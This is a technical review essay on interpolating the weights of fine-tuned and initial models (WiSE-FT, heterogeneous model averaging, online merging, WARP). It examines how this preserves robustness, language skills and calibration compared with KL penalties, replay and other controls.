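When all layers are tuned, the halfway model beats the tuned model on every test set, by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 points on average under shift. It also beats the zero-shot model on average under shift. The paper reports gains over prior work of 4 to 6 points under shift and 1.6 points on ImageNet. At η = 0.4, the interpolated model matches the tuned model's ImageNet accuracy of 86.2% and scores 77.3% under shift, compared with 68.6% for the tuned model.

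The averaged model can outperform both the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned model because the two make different mistakes. When only the last layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the models' outputs. For this case, the team measured the gap between each model's highest and second-highest class scores. The zero-shot model had the larger gap on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model had the larger gap on ImageNet. When the two models disagree, the averaged prediction tends to follow the one with the larger gap, which is often the one better suited to the image.

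On six further shifts, the model at η = 0.5 gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over the tuned model and lost at most 0.3 points on the reference set. The sizes of these gains need some context. The 23.2 points came on YTBB-Robust, a test with video frames, where fine-tuning had cut the score from 95.8 to 66.5 and interpolation brought it back to 89.7. A developer who cared only about those frames should not have fine-tuned at all. The result for iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, is more surprising. The zero-shot model scored only 15.5 on pictures from new locations and the tuned model 39.9, yet their average scored 46.1. (These are F1 scores averaged over species, not accuracies.)

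The best η varied between models. For a vision transformer pre-trained on Google's labelled JFT images, η = 0.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points, while η = 0.8 lowered it by only 0.2 points and still raised accuracy under distribution shift by 2.2 points. BASIC-L, a larger relative of CLIP, was most accurate under shift at η between 0.1 and 0.2, and at η = 0.5 it was slightly less accurate under shift than its zero-shot version.

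### Penalties, early stopping and lower learning rates

Most of the comparisons with other controls use a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. One of these controls adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, which penalizes distance between the fine-tuned and initial weights instead of KL divergence between the two models' outputs.

Suppose the training loss is quadratic, with its minimum at θ₁ and curvature h in some direction. With this penalty, the best weights lie a fraction h/(h + 2λ) of the way from θ₀ to θ₁ in that direction. The penalty would be equivalent to interpolation if the curvature were the same in every direction, but in a real network it varies. With λ = 0.5, the penalty keeps 90% of the movement in a direction with curvature 9 but only half in a direction with curvature 1, whereas interpolation keeps the same share of both. The penalised optimum also has the lowest possible training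 loss for its distance from θ₀, so at that distance interpolation can do better only on some other measure, such as accuracy on new images.

In Wortsman and colleagues' plots, the penalty did not match the best part of the interpolation curve at any strength tested. Early stopping, fewer passes through the data and a lower learning rate did not match it either. The paper doesn't list the penalty strengths for runs that trained all layers, and it shows the gaps only in plots.

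After ten passes through the data, models trained at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. The model trained at the higher rate averaged 53.8% under shift. If the 8 points refer to the same average, the model trained at the lower rate reached about 62%, compared with roughly 63% for interpolated models with similar ImageNet accuracy. A lower learning rate would then have provided most of interpolation's advantage over the standard run, but the developer would have had to choose that rate with almost no help from ImageNet accuracy.

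The last-layer experiments cover more methods because these runs need little computation. The team tried weight-distance penalties with λ from 10⁻⁸ to 500, and several regularisers that ignore the initial model, such as ordinary weight decay. It also tried distillation, which trains the classifier on a mix of the true labels and the zero-shot model's predictions, and varied the share of the predictions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Matching those predictions amounts to penalising the KL divergence from π₀ to π, the opposite direction from the penalty in preference training. Distillation usually did slightly better than the weight-distance penalty. Interpolation matched or beat all these methods, but in some cases the team describes the result as a match where the other method needed more computation. This is therefore weaker evidence against a KL-type penalty than against early stopping.

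One method that operates during training did reach the interpolation curve. An exponential moving average keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it a small step towards the current weights after each update. If the copy starts at θ₀ and keeps a share d of its old value at each of T steps, θ₀ makes up a share dᵀ of the final copy. The final copy is therefore the same as an interpolation between the initial model and an ordinary moving average at η = 1 − dᵀ. Since the copy does not affect the training run, the good result seems to come from averaging weights, whether during the run or afterwards.

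### When the initial model knows too little

The benchmark by Singh and colleagues includes Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue in which the model must detect tumours. The training and test images come from different hospitals. Zero-shot CLIP scored 51.6% on the test images, hardly better than guessing between two classes. Fine-tuning on the full training set raised this to 94.3%, and averaging the weights at η = 0.5 lowered it to 70.6%.

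The result was worse with less training data. Averaged over several small training sets, the tuned model scored 87.7% on new hospitals and the halfway model 60.0%. Choosing the initial or tuned model at random for each image would have given about 69.6%, the midpoint of their accuracies, so the halfway model fell almost 10 points below the straight line between them. On ImageNet and its five shifts, Wortsman and colleagues instead found accuracies on or above the corresponding line for every η.

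Singh and colleagues tried η = 0, 0.5 and 1 on Camelyon and kept 1, which had the best validation accuracy. They report that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method that significantly improved robustness across all their datasets, but at η = 1 their Camelyon model is just the tuned model, without interpolation. They did not test values such as 0.9, which might still have helped.

Low zero-shot accuracy alone does not predict failure. On iWildCam, zero-shot CLIP scored only about 17% on new cameras in the same benchmark, but guessing among 182 species would give about 0.5%. The initial model therefore still had useful knowledge, and η = 0.5 worked well. However, *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also applied η = 0.5 to several fine-tuning methods and found that it made them worse on iWildCam, while it improved all of them on DomainNet,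 where the zero-shot model is strong. The paper attributes the failure to CLIP's weak zero-shot performance. That can't be the whole explanation, given the two earlier successes, and differences in the models or training recipes may also matter.

### Newer models and better penalties

The original result has held up on newer models with strong zero-shot performance. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) includes a test on SigLIP2, a vision-language model. Interpolation at η = 0.5 raised its ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 84.8% and its average accuracy on four distribution-shifted datasets from 60.5% to 72.8%.

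*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports another re-test, which measured lost knowledge directly. A large CLIP-style model was fine-tuned on 200 bird species and then tested on other birds. On one of the paper's measures, averaging at η = 0.5 raised the score for the other birds from 71.6 to 82.3 and the score for the training species from 91.1 to 91.5. The knowledge that fine-tuning appeared to have removed was therefore still largely recoverable.

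Penalties have also improved. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, penalised changes in CLIP's internal features during training. When they computed the penalty on ordinary training pictures, a small CLIP model reached 76.9% on ImageNet and 51.3% under shift, compared with 76.6% and 52.4% for interpolation at η = 0.5, so neither method was clearly better. They then computed the penalty on pictures whose main object they had covered with patches from another picture. A model that has learned to recognise a butterfly by the flower beneath it will respond to such a picture differently from the initial model, so the penalty discourages that shortcut. This version reached 77.5% and 53.1%, higher than interpolation on both measures.

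With the larger ViT-B/16, the penalty reached 82.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 63.3% under shift. The halfway model of Wortsman and colleagues had almost the same accuracy under shift, 63.0%, but only 81.7% on ImageNet. Their model at η = 0.6 is a fairer comparison because it also had 82.4% on ImageNet. It reached 61.9% under shift, 1.4 points less than the penalty.

Interpolating the penalised model helped little. Xiao and colleagues found that only values of η close to 1 improved accuracy under shift, and these values slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. A middle value such as 0.5 was no longer near the best. They suggest that their training may have moved the weights out of the low-loss region that contains the initial model and most ordinarily fine-tuned models. Another possibility is that the penalty had already preserved what interpolation usually restores, leaving little to gain even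 on a smooth path.

In other experiments, interpolation slightly improved a model that was already constrained during training. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents DiVE, which constrains how the model's representations move during training. Interpolation raised DiVE's accuracy from 82.5% to 82.6% on ImageNet, from 63.2% to 63.5% under distribution shift, and from 63.7% to 64.6% on other zero-shot tasks. With interpolation, a less constrained method, FLYP, matched DiVE's ImageNet accuracy but scored only 62.3% under shift and 57.3% on the other zero-shot tasks. The team chose η by ImageNet accuracy, so a smaller value might have preserved more of FLYP's zero-shot accuracy while lowering its ImageNet accuracy.

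*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) comes closest to isolating the two controls. The team adapted a video search model to handle questions about time. They trained it with and without a "keep loss", a term meant to preserve its general search ability, and interpolated the version trained without this loss at η = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Training with the keep loss reached the same point as interpolation in one run, without a search for η. Training also included a loss on pairs of examples, to which the team attributes the method's advantage over interpolating a plainly tuned model.

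These results suggest that interpolation's early advantage over penalties may not be general. Interpolation beat a simple penalty on weight distance, but penalties that target particular features or skills have matched it or done slightly better. These targeted penalties take more work to design, and the developer has to decide before training what to protect.

### Labels instead of a learned reward

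The supervised experiments don't test the main danger of preference training, which is that the model learns to exploit the reward model. The classifier has no reward model. It is trained on labeled pictures, and its accuracy on new pictures measures more or less what the developer wants.

A penalty has less influence on the training of a classifier than on that of a language model trained with reinforcement learning. The classifier sees the same labelled pictures whatever it predicts, whereas a KL penalty in reinforcement learning also affects which answers the language model learns from. Comparisons on ImageNet can't measure the value of that effect, so they may underestimate what a developer gives up by training without a penalty.

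## Experiments that measure lost language skills

Lin and colleagues compared interpolation with penalties and other controls when training a language model on preferences. They plotted the model's reward against its performance on older skills that the training damages. Interpolation gave the best trade-off in most of their tests, including one against a KL penalty, but the model they interpolated in that test had probably already been trained with a KL penalty.

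### One model and three groups of skills

The main experiments use OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The team chose it partly because its pre-training data is public, which let them test methods that reuse this data. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and treated the result as the initial model. For preference training, they used the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues and a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RSF). In each of ten rounds, the current model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the current model trains on the selected answers. The next round starts from the updated model.

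RSF has no KL penalty, so this experiment tests interpolation on an unpenalised model. RSF still limits drift, because each round trains the model towards a policy fairly close to the previous one. A policy that always gives the best of n sampled answers has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n from the policy that generated them, which is about 2.5 nats for n = 32. The total drift over ten rounds can be much larger, but reinforcement learning without a penalty can drift further still.

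Lin and colleagues tested reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. They scored reading by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. They scored common sense by accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The losses differed greatly in size. In their plots, translation ranges from about 5 to 30 BLEU and reading from about 11 to 18 F1, but common-sense accuracy ranges only from about 54% to 55%, so it is hardly useful for comparing methods.

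### Rivals other than the KL penalty

The team compared interpolation with seven methods that need no pre-training data:

- Early stopping keeps the model from round 2, 4, 6 or 8.
- An L1 penalty charges for the sum of the absolute changes in the weights.
- An L2 penalty charges for the Euclidean distance from the initial weights.
- Distillation penalises the squared difference between the output probabilities of the current and initial models, which makes it the closest of the seven to a KL penalty.
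- LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that the network adds to them.
- A moving average blends weights from different points in the run.
- Grafting keeps the changes in only a selected part of the weights.

Like these methods, interpolation reduced both the skill losses and the reward, but its curve lay above nearly all of theirs on the plots of reward against skill. Lin and colleagues mention the moving average as one of the methods that interpolation beat, but they don't name the exceptions in the text.

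The set-up may have favoured interpolation. To combine RSF with a penalty, the team collected the winning answers from the ordinary run and trained the initial model on them again with the penalty added, rather than repeating the whole procedure. The penalty could therefore affect how closely the model imitated those answers but not which answers it sampled, which put penalties at the same disadvantage as in the classifier experiments. The distillation penalty is the closest counterpart to a KL penalty, but the team tried only three strengths of it, each 100 times the last, leaving large gaps untested.

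### Replay of earlier data

Lin and colleagues also tested experience replay, which mixes pre-training text into preference training, much as Ouyang and colleagues had done. They varied the amount of replayed text from a quarter to four times the amount of alignment data. Replay beat interpolation on reading, but interpolation did better on common sense and translation.

The team's explanation is that replay covered too little of the original data. The alignment data had 400 million tokens and the pre-training data had 1.2 trillion, so even the largest replay sample held about 0.13% of the original text. (The paper gives 0.03%, which would fit a sample of 400 million tokens.) A random sample that small may contain very little of the text that a particular skill, such as French, depends on.

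Replay can work much better than this. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own replay text and added a KL penalty on that text to the training loss. In one experiment, they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote the beginnings of scientific articles, essays and Python programs. With the KL penalty on this text, the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. Replaying another model's pre-training data with plain next-token training caused more forgetting than using no replay.

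Unlike the usual KL penalty in RLHF, this kind covers general text instead of the training prompts, and it measures the divergence from π₀ to π on text that π₀ wrote. It could therefore protect a model's French even if the preference data contains no French, an advantage it would share with interpolation. However, these experiments used supervised training, and the Verilog experiment compared the penalty with ordinary fine-tuning and other forms of replay, not with a sweep over η.

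Marek and colleagues also found a limit to what such a penalty can preserve. They trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which left it with almost no spare capacity. When they then trained it further on Spanish, its English got worse, and changing the strength of the penalty only traded ability in one language for ability in the other. A model with the same architecture, first trained on 20 tokens per parameter, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.

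### The comparison with the KL penalty

To test the KL penalty, Lin and colleagues switched from RSF to PPO. They compared penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and plotted reward against reading comprehension. A larger penalty preserved some reading ability, but the penalised runs lay below the interpolation curve, and the team judged interpolation much more effective.

The paper does not state which PPO model is at the tuned end of the interpolation curve. The plot has separate points for LoRA runs at all three penalty coefficients (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), but it has no separate point for the run that trained all the weights at 0.05, so that run is probably the tuned end of the curve. If so, the experiment started from a lightly penalised model and compared two ways of restraining it further, either averaging its weights with the initial model or retraining with a penalty two or four times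 as large. Interpolation would then have done better when used in addition to a small penalty, not in place of one.

Lin and colleagues had no finished PPO model with a weaker penalty that was worth interpolating. Lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as expected. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching the highest possible reward and ended up worse than the model trained at 0.05. A collapsing model would suddenly refuse to answer or write incomplete sentences, and its reward would drop. The team saw this pattern across more than 20 runs.

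Averaging such a model with the initial one is unlikely to help much, because neither model has a high reward. In these runs, the KL penalty kept training stable enough for the model to learn something useful. Checkpoints from before a collapse might have been a better starting point for averaging. The team could reach a much higher reward by going back three iterations and resetting the critic (the network PPO uses to estimate future reward), although the model usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations. The comparison with the KL penalty does not include an interpolation sweep from an unpenalised checkpoint saved before a collapse.

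In the ideal case, interpolating the β = 0.05 model at η = 0.5 would have matched the run at β = 0.1, and η = 0.25 would have matched β = 0.2. The interpolated models did better than those runs. Averaging weights may protect reading ability where a penalty on chat prompts does not, because it moves the model back toward the initial model on every kind of prompt. The retrained models may also have been further from their optima, which is plausible given how unstable PPO was. Neither axis of the plot is KL divergence, so the two explanations can't be separated from it. The plot also has only two fully trained models with a larger penalty, so it gives at best a rough idea of the penalised frontier.

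The team probably never compared a KL penalty with interpolation of an unpenalised model. They interpolated an unpenalised model in the RSF experiments but did not compare it with a KL penalty. The PPO experiments included that comparison, but the interpolated model was probably penalised.

### Feature diversity

Lin and colleagues explain the recovered skills in terms of features, the properties of an input that a model relies on. Suppose a classifier uses n features, each of which fails with probability p and then points to a random class. A second classifier for the same classes uses n different features. Their average can use all 2n features, and it is less likely that most of these fail together. With two classes, n = 20 and p = 0.8, the paper's formula gives an accuracy of about 82% for each classifier and about 90% for the average.

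The gain disappears if both classifiers use the same features. It also disappears if they solve unrelated tasks, because one classifier's features carry no information about the other's classes. Averaging should therefore help most when the two tasks are similar but the models rely on different features.

It is less clear how much the models' features can overlap before the argument fails. According to the formula, two classifiers that share half of their features would still reach about 85% accuracy after averaging. But the formula appears to describe averaging the two models' outputs. The paper defines weight averaging as averaging both the choice of features and the classifier applied to them, so a feature that both models use counts four times as much as a feature that only one uses. The accuracy calculated from this definition shows no gain once the models share half of their features.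 An initial model and its tuned version probably share far more than half, so in this simple setting feature diversity would explain little of the recovery.

If the argument is right, interpolating the early layers of a language model should help more than interpolating later ones, because the early layers handle basic matters such as the meaning of words, which chat, reading and translation all need. To test this, the team divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into the first 8, the middle 9 and the last 9. They interpolated one part at a time and left the other two as they were after preference training.

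The three parts gave clearly different trade-offs. Interpolating the first 8 layers improved both the reward and reading comprehension, and the team found the same for models trained with DPO and PPO. This agrees with the prediction, but a simpler explanation could be that preference training makes some changes to the early layers that help neither the reward nor the old skills, and interpolation removes some of them.

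### A separate coefficient for each part of the network

The layer test led to a method called heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each of the three parts its own coefficient. The developer fixes the average of the three coefficients, so that the whole model stays about as far from the initial model as before, and looks for the combination that gives the highest reward. Searching for it directly would take another round of reinforcement learning, so HMA instead takes about 2,000 high-reward answers from the tuned model and chooses the coefficients that make these answers most likely.

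This search does not need examples of the skills the developer wants to preserve. That is useful because developers rarely have test data for everything a model can do, and tuning the coefficients on one skill can fail to preserve another. When Lin and colleagues used an earlier method, AdaMerging, to set a coefficient for each of the 26 layers from labelled reading questions, the resulting model did poorly on common-sense questions.

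HMA improved on ordinary interpolation for each training algorithm. Dividing the network more finely, into six or nine parts, raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the search had more freedom to fit the reward.

Lin and colleagues recommend a coefficient of α = 0.2, which they found reduces the alignment tax without lowering reward. Their formula applies α to the tuned model, which would make the recommended model four-fifths initial model, but their plots suggest the reverse. Models with α between 0.2 and 0.4 have rewards of 6.6 to 7.0, at the top of the 5.0 to 7.0 range in the main comparison, where one would expect models close to the tuned one. The recommended setting is therefore very likely η = 0.8, or four-fifths tuned model.

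The team tried HMA at this setting on two released chat models. The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (accuracy) | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

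All eight scores rose slightly. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so the increase in win rate amounts to about ten answers for Zephyr-7B-β and fewer than two for Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The gains in reading are more convincing because both models improved by more than a point. Zephyr's developers had trained it with DPO, whose objective includes a KL penalty, so these results are also evidence that interpolation can supplement such a penalty.

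### Merging at every training step

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, by a team that works on Alibaba's Qwen models, reports a less favourable result for one-off merging. On average, the merged models outperformed even the SFT model across tests of skill, but they scored significantly lower than the RLHF model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Lin and colleagues had measured the benefit of preference training mainly with the reward model, not with GPT-4-judged benchmarks like these. The mixing coefficients may also have differed.

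The Qwen team's alternative merges during training. An ordinary optimiser computes a change Δ to the weights at each step and adds it. The online merging optimiser makes this update instead:

θ ← θ + (1 − c) · F(Δ) + c · F(θ₀ − θ_pre).

Here θ_pre is the weights before supervised fine-tuning, so θ₀ − θ_pre is the change made by this stage. The number c sets the share of that change in the update, and F discards some entries. In the OnDARE version, F keeps each entry with a fixed probability. OnTIES keeps the largest entries and, where the two changes have opposite signs, applies only the larger one.

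Each step adds a little more of the weight change from supervised fine-tuning, so the model keeps moving in that direction while it learns preferences. This is not interpolation towards the initial model, because nothing in the formula pulls the weights back to θ₀. The team first considered merging the complete weight changes at every step, which would have been closer to repeated interpolation, but found that version unstable and slow to converge. It also required an extra copy of the pre-trained weights in memory.

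"Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment" tests the OnDARE optimiser on Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, mainly using DPO and about 61,000 pairs of answers. Varying only β in DPO produced the usual trade-off, in which a stronger penalty preserved skills but lowered preference scores. The paper reports that OnDARE did better than one-off merging and standard ways of limiting drift, including the KL penalty, across 12 skill benchmarks and two benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

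OnDARE needs a separate training run for each value of c, so it lacks the main practical advantage of interpolation. It is also used on top of DPO, with β still in the loss, so it is more an alternative to interpolation after training than to the penalty.

### Recovering calibration

Post-training can also damage a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group a model's answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group.

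Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of released models before and after their full post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8% and its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53. All seven models compared became much worse calibrated, including those whose accuracy rose. The main cause was overconfidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to more than 90% without a similar rise in accuracy.

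The team then interpolated between each pair of models. At η = 0 their model is the pre-trained base rather than an SFT checkpoint, so interpolation undoes part of the supervised fine-tuning along with the preference training. In most experiments they moved along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but straight-line averaging also gave better trade-offs than expected from the two original models.

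For the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best merge was more than four points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the instruction-tuned model, and it also beat the base model. For smaller Gemma models the gain was marginal. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on GPQA, where the model at η = 0.7 scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned model. Its ECE was 0.065, down from 0.320 for the tuned model. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the drop in ECE is firmer evidence than the small gain in accuracy. The team also chose the best points from a sweep, which tends to overstate their results slightly.

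Temperature scaling is a simpler remedy for overconfidence alone. It divides all the logits by one number, which makes the model less confident but can't improve accuracy, because the model's preferred answer stays the same. The merged models are more accurate than the tuned ones, so they must differ in more than confidence. Hu and colleagues link the improvement to linear mode connectivity, but have no formal theory of why a merged model would be more accurate than both the initial and the tuned model.

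Merging can also restore variety in a model's answers. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that people give, the best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model. A model does badly on this task if it always gives the same confident answer or if it has not learned to follow the instructions.

The best η depends on what the developer wants to keep. On the knowledge tests, it was around 0.4 to 0.5 for the larger models. But as η increased, the models kept getting better at following precise instructions while their calibration got worse, so a model chosen for MMLU-Pro follows instructions less precisely than it would at a higher η. Going past the tuned model made results catastrophically worse, in line with what Zheng and colleagues found when they extrapolated from a pre-trained base. The team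 worked with released models, so they could not compare interpolation with retraining at a larger β. Their results show what interpolation can add to whatever restraint the developers had already applied.

### Failures in long text

Most of these tests require only a short answer or a choice between options. Even the replies that Lin and colleagues scored for reward were limited to 196 tokens. A merged model could do well on all of these tests and still write long texts badly.

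*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (2026) reports that merging can make a model's text degenerate even when its overall performance appears to improve. Degeneration usually means that the text starts to repeat itself or stops making sense. The experiments cover both interpolation and extrapolation, in sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the three merging methods in these experiments, TIES-Merging and DARE-TIES, discard some of the weight changes before combining the rest, so their failures may not occur with plain averaging. The third, Task Arithmetic, adds a multiple of the weight change to a base model, which is the same as interpolation when there is only one tuned model. A developer who sweeps over η should therefore read some long answers from the chosen model before trusting its benchmark scores.

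## Experiments that plot reward against KL divergence

Lin and colleagues measured drift by lost reading comprehension, whereas Ramé and colleagues measured it by KL divergence. Ramé and colleagues' interpolated models had higher reward at a given KL divergence than checkpoints from the training runs used to make them. But those runs had a KL penalty, and much of the gain came from merging the models from two runs before interpolating.

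### How WARP works

WARP, short for Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies, repeats a four-step round:

1. The developer trains two or more copies of the initial model separately with reinforcement learning. Each copy has a KL penalty, but the reference model is a moving average of that copy's own weights.
2. The developer merges the trained copies into one model.
3. The developer interpolates between the merged model and the weights from which the round began. This is LITI.
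4. The developer takes the interpolated model at η = 0.3 as the starting point for the next round.

After the last round, a sweep over η between the SFT checkpoint and the final merged model gives the frontier.

The moving reference in the first step begins at the initial weights and follows the policy:

θ_ref ← (1 − μ) · θ_ref + μ · θ.

With μ = 0.01, the weights in this average are about 100 training steps old. A policy can therefore be far from π₀ and still receive only a small penalty, as long as it moved there slowly.

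As a simplified case, suppose the developer trains to the exact optimum for β, makes the result the new reference, and trains again. Each repetition multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after t repetitions the policy is the optimum for a fixed penalty of β/t towards π₀. The moving reference therefore acts like an ordinary KL penalty that gets weaker during training, which slows the policy's drift without limiting how far it can eventually go. Interpolation then reduces the total drift.

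The merging step uses spherical interpolation. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two runs made to the weights, and Ω the angle between them. An equal merge adds this to the initial weights:

( sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω ) · (δ₁ + δ₂).

Ramé and colleagues found that Ω was close to 90 degrees, even though the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. At that angle, spherical merging keeps about 71% of each run's change, and the merged change is as long as either original. An ordinary average would keep 50% of each and be only 71% as long. It would lie on the line between the initial model and the spherical merge, at η = 0.71, and so already includes some interpolation towards the initial model. In practice this relationship is only approximate, because they merged each of the model's 28 layers separately and the angles varied.

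Merging can improve a policy because the two runs probably learn some of the same useful behaviour, and each also picks up different accidental changes. The runs' weight changes can affect the outputs in similar ways even if they are at right angles. If the logits are roughly linear in the weights, keeping 71% of each run's weight change makes the shared part about 1.4 times as large as in a single run and leaves the accidental part about the same size. Interpolating a single run with its initial model shrinks both parts equally.

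### Results on Gemma 7B

The team fine-tuned Gemma 7B, an open Google model, on conversation prompts. They used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, and normally trained for 9,000 steps. The rewards below are all negative, so −0.46 is better than −0.62.

Ramé and colleagues first trained models with the SFT checkpoint as a fixed reference. The reward levelled off near −0.62 with β = 0.1 and near −0.46 with β = 0.01. With β = 0, both the reward and the KL divergence rose very quickly, and the team stopped the run when the KL divergence reached 200, after about 1,000 steps. They attribute most of that rise in reward to exploitation of the reward model.

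A run with the moving reference and β = 0.1 had a better frontier than these runs. However, the run with a fixed reference and β = 0.01 matched it at low KL divergence and fell behind only once its own reward stopped rising. Strengthening the penalty on the moving-reference run, by doubling β or halving μ, improved its frontier slightly but slowed training.

The team then merged two moving-reference runs and interpolated the result with the initial model at η = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The interpolated models lay consistently above both runs' training trajectories. As η fell, KL divergence dropped proportionally more than reward. Merging more runs, up to five, raised the frontier further, and the team repeated this experiment five times to measure the variation.

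Longer training also improved the interpolated models, even at low KL divergence, where training for a long time and choosing a small η worked better than training briefly and choosing a larger one. In the ideal case, longer training would only move the policy further along the same frontier, so the improvement suggests that the shorter runs had drifted in ways that earned little reward.

Repeating the whole procedure raised the frontier again, although the gains became small after a few rounds. Starting the second round from η = 0.3 gave better results at a KL divergence below 65, and starting from η = 0.5 did so at high KL divergence, so the best choice depended on how much drift the developer would accept. Ramé and colleagues compare η to a learning rate, since smaller steps improve the result but require more rounds.

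Interpolating back towards the initial model also restored some variety to the model's answers. The team generated two answers to the same prompt and measured their similarity. The answers became more alike as KL divergence rose during training, and the relationship between similarity and KL divergence was the same for the interpolated models.

### How much of the gain comes from interpolation

WARP combines so many changes that its overall success is weak evidence about the effect of LITI alone. In an appendix, Ramé and colleagues test interpolation on a single run, without merging. They report that the gain in reward was "significantly reduced" compared with two merged runs. Averaging four late checkpoints from the same run before interpolating did not help. They conclude that merging needs independent runs, which differ more than checkpoints from a single run.

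The large gains in the main experiments require at least two runs, so they don't show that a developer could replace a series of penalised runs with one run and a sweep over η.

The single run also had a KL penalty. Ramé and colleagues do not report applying LITI to the β = 0 run, so it is unknown whether interpolation could have rescued it. They did track a moving average of the weights in the runs with a fixed reference, apparently including the β = 0 run. At a given KL divergence, the averaged weights earned at least as much reward as the current weights. With μ = 0.01, the initial weights make up 37% of such an average after 100 steps but almost nothing after 1,000. For most of even the short β = 0 run, the average therefore mainly smoothed recent weights rather than moving them back towards π₀.

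The comparison with fixed penalties is also indirect. The interpolated models beat the moving-reference runs they were made from, which did at least as well as the fixed-reference runs. The interpolated frontier therefore probably lies above the fixed-penalty runs too, but it may not beat the best that a fixed penalty can do. The values β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 are a factor of ten apart, and the best penalty for a given level of drift could be between them.

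The extra computation is another reason for caution. A single run takes 9,000 steps, so two merged runs take 18,000. WARP took 46,000 steps for its first three rounds and 66,000 for all five. A developer could use the steps for three rounds to train five full-length penalised runs instead, each with a different value of β. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but see it as an advantage, because WARP can use it to produce a better model.

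These experiments support the narrower conclusion that developers may not need to keep the policy close to the initial model throughout training. They can instead use the KL penalty to keep each stage of training gradual, then interpolate with the initial model to set the final amount of drift.

### The reward model as judge

In most of these experiments, the reward on the vertical axis came from the same reward model used to train the policies. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no larger one for an independent check. They also warn that it matches human preferences accurately only at low KL divergence. The plot is therefore least reliable at the high end of the frontier, where extra rounds and merged runs reach rewards that other methods don't.

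Reward models often favour long answers, and the policies wrote longer answers as their KL divergence rose. At the same KL divergence, the model from the third round wrote longer answers than the model from the first. Some of the reward gained by repeating WARP may therefore have come from length. The team trained another policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per token, which made its answers much shorter. Merging it with a policy trained without this penalty reduced the length and also improved the frontier of reward against KL divergence.

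Ramé and colleagues also compared some models' answers side by side with those of three open Mistral models, apparently with a language model as judge. An answer earned 0.5 points if it was slightly better, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better, with the same amounts subtracted for worse answers. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
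|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's release | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Single run with a moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

One round of WARP clearly improved on the single run, so at least part of the gain was real. Scores stopped improving after the third round. But this test does not separate the effect of interpolation from the effects of merging and additional training, and it includes no model trained with a fixed reference.

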